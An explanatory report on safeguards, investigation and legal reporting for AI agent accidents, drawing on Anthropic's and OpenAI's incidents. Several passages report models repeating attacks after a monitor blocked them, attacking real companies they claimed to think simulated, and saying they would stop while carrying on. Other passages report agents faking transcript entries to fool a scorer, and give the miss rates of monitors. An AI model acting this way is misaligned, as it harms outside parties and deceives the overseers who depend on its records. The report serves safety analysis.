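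Blocking an action is also not enough if the agent then tries something similar. In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after auto mode blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar attack and was blocked again. Anthropic's newer monitors for its own tests end the task and alert a person when they detect an attempt to escape. Ending the task is safer with a persistent model, but each false alarm then wastes a whole run.

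### Emergency stops and safe states

An emergency stop is for cases where the other safeguards have failed or nobody knows what is wrong. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop one: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, and halting it with the power still on. The standard allows only the first two as emergency stops.

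Closing the program may not fully stop an AI agent, because it may have scheduled deletions, started other agents or left a script running on another machine. Someone also has to revoke its access tokens and cancel its queued jobs, preferably with one command that works even if the agent's own server does not respond. Staff need to practise using this command and be allowed to use it without asking a manager, because they will hesitate when a mistaken stop could ruin days of work.

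Stopping can also be dangerous. A safe state has to suit the equipment and its surroundings:

| System | What a sudden stop does | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car on a motorway | Leaves an obstacle in fast traffic | Slow down with warning lights on, and leave the lane if the way is clear |
| Batteries supplying 200 megawatts to a grid | Removes as much power as the loss of a large power station | Keep to a fixed output, then reduce it as other stations take over |
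| Air blowers at a wastewater plant | Starves the bacteria while sewage keeps arriving | Run the blowers at a fixed rate |
| Agent moving customer records | Leaves some records in the old system and some in the new | Finish or undo the whole batch |

Pulling over can also do harm, as in the Cruise collision, so the car needs working sensors and some ability to assess the situation just when its main system is least reliable. Manufacturers can give the fallback its own sensors, computer and power supply, but this adds cost, weight and parts to test.

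On a grid, timing matters more than location. If the battery agent misbehaves while the batteries are discharging, disconnecting them could cause a power cut. It would be better to take control away from the agent but leave the batteries running under their simple site controllers, on a schedule the operator should have agreed in advance. This would give the operator some time to find other power, though even full batteries run flat after two hours at full power.

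### Backups the agent cannot reach

The last safeguard for data is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot change or delete. The company can keep it in a different account and set the storage to block any deletion for a fixed period, even by an administrator.

If the company makes a copy every night, it can lose up to a day's work. Restoring two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second then takes nearly three hours, not counting the time to check that the result works. More frequent copies and a standby system reduce the lost work and the delay, but the company has to pay for them all year.

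Backups can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the water company keeps each nightly copy for 30 days and its agent deletes a storm station's settings at the start of a dry summer. If nobody notices for four months, every remaining copy will lack the settings. Keeping one copy a month for several years would solve this at little cost. The company should also regularly restore a copy to a spare machine, since otherwise it may learn only during an emergency that its backups don't work.

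### Calculating the effect of several safeguards

Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous errors a year, and three independent safeguards stand between these errors and an accident.

| Safeguard | How often it fails | Errors that get past it each year |
|---|---|---|
| Access limit | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Live monitor | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Separate limit on the equipment | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |

The expected rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years on average. No single safeguard is especially good. If the company removed the limit on the equipment to save money, it could expect an accident every ten years.

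The failure rates need evidence. One in ten is realistic for a monitor, since auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in one of Anthropic's tests and 17% in another. To support a rate of 1 in 100 for the limit, the company would have to trigger it about 300 times without a failure, by the rule of three.

The bigger problem is the word "independent". Take two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, they fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a faulty sensor. Engineers call this share beta (β), and the calculation has two parts:

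- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

The total is 0.001081, or about 0.11%, roughly 11 times the first figure. With ten dangerous errors a year, the company could expect an accident about every 90 years instead of every 1,000.

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared failures alone would still disable all three 0.1% of the time. Reducing the shared portion of the first two safeguards' failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower their joint failure rate to about 0.02%. A company with two decent safeguards will often gain more by making them different from each other than by adding a third.

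Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers gives a rough measure of this effect. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their failures had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how often both failed.

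A false belief can also be a shared cause, as it was for Mythos 5 and the offline monitor. If a pumping station kept its own copy of its settings, its pumps would still start when it rained, even if the agent wrongly believed the station had closed.

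## Investigating and reporting accidents

Suppose the water company's safeguards all fail and sewage reaches the river. To find out why the agent deleted the storm station's settings, the company's managers will need records from the time of the deletion and people who can interpret them. They could start by asking the agent, and it would probably give a fluent answer, but, as at PocketOS, an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence.

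### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's accident into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works, such as its training, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding code around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how the user described the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are mistakes in carrying out the job, and they come closest to the harm. The framework divides them into four steps, which at the water company might look like this:

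| Step | Possible error | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never opened the list of storm stations | Show the type of station beside each record |
| Understanding | It read the list, but still took four months of silence to mean the station had closed | Explain in the instructions how storm stations behave |
| Decision-making | It noted that the station might be in use, and deleted the settings anyway | Make the database refuse |
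| Action execution | It planned to archive the settings, but sent the command that deletes them | Redesign the tool |

The categories describe flaws that people can observe in the agent's output, and the word "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. They are useful because the same deletion needs a different fix in each category.

To tell the rows apart, investigators need the right records:

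| Record | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, training documents, lists of changes between versions | System factors |
| The user's request, web pages and other outside information, and each tool's version, permissions, errors and state | Contextual factors |
| The model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each | All three |
| The exact model version and settings, and access to run it again | All three |

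A company that keeps only its database's own log can find out what the agent deleted, but can hardly tell why. Records also have to be kept until investigators need them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. If the storm station's settings were deleted at the start of a dry summer, the record of the agent's reasoning would be gone long before the flood. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Even that would have been too short for the early Claude Opus 4.6 run of January 2026, which Anthropic found about seven months later. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents in riskier jobs. This seems a fair compromise, because keeping everything for years would create a huge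 collection of private conversations.

The framework's contextual factors cover tasks, tools and information, but omit people's roles, such as those of the supervisor who went to a meeting and the manager who let accounts take a week. Ezell and colleagues mention an older aviation scheme with separate levels for unsafe supervision and for the organisation, and an investigator would do well to add both. The framework is also largely untested. The paper's worked example is a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and public information was insufficient to establish why the model had followed instructions in a malicious email.

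### Four ways to examine a model's behaviour

Anthropic used four methods on the accidents in its cybersecurity exercises:

| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | Compare the model's written reasoning with its actions | Models do not write down everything that affects what they do |
| Follow-up questions | Stop the transcript at some point and insert a question | The wording changes the answer |
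| Re-runs with altered evidence | Change what the model sees and count what it does next | The model inherits its earlier decisions, and another model has to invent the tools' replies |
| Internal activity | Translate or score the activity inside the network | The translation may be false |

A model's answers to follow-up questions can be a poor guide to its conduct. Researchers asked Anthropic's internal research model 300 times whether it would carry on if it knew for certain its target was real. In 225 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The supposed audience also affects the answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

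Evidence from inside the network is even harder to interpret. One tool detected traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. The difference suggests unspoken doubt, but it is small. A second tool described about 4% of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisation. Anthropic suggests that this tool may only have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

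Re-runs come closest to an experiment because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same. AI graders sorted most of the results, and people could not check them all by hand, so a difference between two versions of a re-run is more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic says it trusts transcripts and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is surprising for these cases, because the company had misjudged the accidents in July by taking the models' reasoning at face value, and the re-runs did much to correct the mistake. The re-runs deserve at least as much weight as evidence of why a model acted.

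Investigators also have to check whether a transcript is genuine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face and found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents had worked out how to show one command in the record while running another. The investigators found only small tests, which were meant to fool an automatic scorer and were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most sensitive systems. At a minimum, the record should be stored where the agent cannot alter it.

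The volume of evidence was the other difficulty. The investigators had six days on site to examine 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them longer than ten novels. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. A second analysis by another developer's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to agree to let the data leave the company.

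### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it concluded that the cases also showed misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It had wanted to disclose the cases quickly, which left little time to do more than read what Claude had written.

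The revision is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic. A reckless model is a flaw in the company's product, whereas a misconfigured test is embarrassing but can be fixed quickly. Anthropic does have some interest in the revised account, however, since it cites the cases as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI, a policy it supports.

The two labels conflict less than they seem to. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the open internet connection and the false briefing were contextual factors, and leaving out the training tasks that rewarded giving up was probably a system factor. Mythos 5 made an error of understanding when it concluded that PyPI was simulated. Opus 4.7 made an error of decision-making when it attacked a company it had identified as real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply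 chain, because one partner had built all four exercises. The partner's mistake explains why the models could reach outsiders, but without it the models would have had the same habits and Anthropic would have known less about them.

Anthropic had some warning. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic had published both cases as examples of model behaviour, but it did not closely track biased reasoning or measure it from one training run to the next until it investigated the accidents.

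According to the September assessment, the search of 481 million transcripts began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known cases but nothing else as serious.

Finding all four is weak evidence that the search works, because a method that missed half of all such cases would still find four out of four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. And a scan for internet access would overlook an agent that damaged something inside the company. The result makes it unlikely that there were dozens more cases like these, but it doesn't show that there were none.

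METR has agreed to investigate all four cases for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the accidents, and employees are allowed to give it confidential information. As of late November 2026, METR's list of publications had no report on the cases, but the list is incomplete, since it also lacks the Hugging Face report. Most of the public account of Anthropic's accidents still comes from Anthropic.

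### Who investigates

| | The company itself | Invited outsiders | A public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI after Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The NTSB after the Tempe crash |
| Who sets the questions | The company | Both sides, by agreement | The investigators |
| Access to evidence | Everything it has kept | What the company supplies | Power to demand records |
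| Who decides what to publish | The company | The outsiders, after redactions | The investigators |

A company investigating its own accident can start immediately and already knows its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal reconstruction in which outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked the main findings. But in an internal investigation, the people being investigated choose what to look for.

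Wijk and colleagues were limited to seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The investigators took no payment. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

The investigators got better evidence by persisting, whereas a company under no outside pressure might have stopped at the first set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for steps of the break-in. That method was likely to favour the agents that had attacked. In two draft reports the investigators complained of gaps in the evidence, and METR says OpenAI invited them back both times. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that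 had used the message board. They then traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

A public body such as the NTSB can investigate without being invited. American law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to be guarded. But the NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse an AI accident in depth. A public body for AI would probably have to borrow specialists from the industry, as air-accident investigators do from aircraft manufacturers, while keeping control of the questions and the report.

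### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began letting assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, on the condition that evaluators hold no shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

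That is a clear improvement on the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own document to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could also have stopped them from publishing, though it redacted nothing.

The right to redact a report can matter almost as much as the right to veto it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's conclusions without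 seeing it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Before they publish, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They may explain publicly the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

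These arrangements could save time after an accident, though none is mainly for investigating accidents. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests, but it did not agree terms with the investigators until 29 July. Assessors who already had desks, accounts and a contract could have started on 20 July, if the contract covered accidents.

### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules now require some AI companies to report accidents to a government:

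| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, if they have signed, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
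| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Both European rules concern serious incidents. Under the Act, these are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident can count even if the AI system causes it indirectly, for example through a wrong reading that leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment. The company may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

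Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as recruitment or the safety of the water supply, or by the product that contains them, such as a medical device. The European Commission issued draft guidance on the article in September 2025. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules would take effect no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for products. Without them in force, Article 73 applies to almost no systems.

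Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they signed the voluntary code of practice. The code sets specific deadlines for these reports.

California's law is narrower. It took effect in January 2026 and covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
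- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, through one of several listed routes.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

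### What the rules would have caught

| Event | Article 73, if fully in force | EU duty for general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No | Probably not | No |
| Amazon | No | Probably not | No |
| Hugging Face | No | Probably, within five days | Arguable |

A coding agent is not a high-risk system, and nobody was hurt at PocketOS. Anthropic, as the model's developer, might have had to report serious harm to property, but a weekend without bookings probably falls short of that, especially since Railway recovered the data. Under the EU's data-protection rules, an accidental loss of personal data can be a breach, so a rental firm with European customers might have had 72 hours to notify a regulator. The firm would not have to mention that an AI agent caused the loss.

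The loss of one cost-reporting tool at Amazon was far less serious than an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure would be. Amazon could keep its review internal, and the public learned of the agent's role only from a newspaper.

The European reporting duty may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it concerns models on the EU market and the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. The code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, so if the duty applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the attack to the AI Office. Meeting that deadline would not have been a burden, since OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

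Under California law, the incident could fit only the fourth kind of event. The agents falsified records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this did not count as deceiving the developer and did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. Whether the law covers a break-in by 700 agents at another company should not depend on such a fine distinction.

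All of these deadlines start when a company finds out about an accident, so OpenAI could take almost eight weeks to understand the message board without being late, and Anthropic's January accident would have become reportable in August. A company that searches its records less will have less to report. Asking companies to state in every report how long the problem went unnoticed, and why, would at least make slow detection visible.

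The water company probably wouldn't have to report the accident under the Act either. Its agent tidied a database and was not a safety component, and the Act's list covers water supply but not sewage. Environmental law would require the company to report the spill, but it could truthfully give the cause as "pumps failed to start" without mentioning the agent.

### Near misses and the fear of liability

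The aviation industry began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that followed a similar near miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of their mistakes to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

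The Decoder describes a proposal by METR with a similar division of labour, in which AI companies would log all cases of agents acting against people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Extending this to companies that use agents would bring in many more reports. If 50,000 of them each reported one near miss a month, the total would be 600,000 a year, six times what aviation's system handles. At an hour per report, each company would spend only 12 hours a year, so the heavier burden would fall on whoever had to read all the reports. A short form would help, covering the model version, what the agent had access to, what it tried to do, and what stopped it.

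Liability is the stronger objection. According to Ezell and colleagues, uncertainty about how the law will treat accident records discourages companies from documenting accidents fully. A frank report could become the main evidence in a customer's lawsuit, so a careful lawyer would advise saying little. A reasonable answer would be to keep the report out of lawsuits while still allowing people to sue over the company's conduct. The car-rental firms could then have sued over the lost bookings and used PocketOS's ordinary records, but not its confidential account of what went wrong. SB 53 provides part of this protection by exempting reports from the state's public-records law.

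Confidentiality would work better for users of agents than for developers, because a report from one of thousands of small software firms is easy to make anonymous. Only a handful of laboratories build frontier models, so if one reported that its model had spent a day attacking the wrong company, its competitors could probably guess which laboratory it was.

Driverless cars are the best argument for making some reports compulsory. Researchers could compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers only because they had compulsory crash reports and the company's mileage. A similar rule for AI agents should therefore require the largest developers to report how many tasks their agents carried out and how many went wrong.
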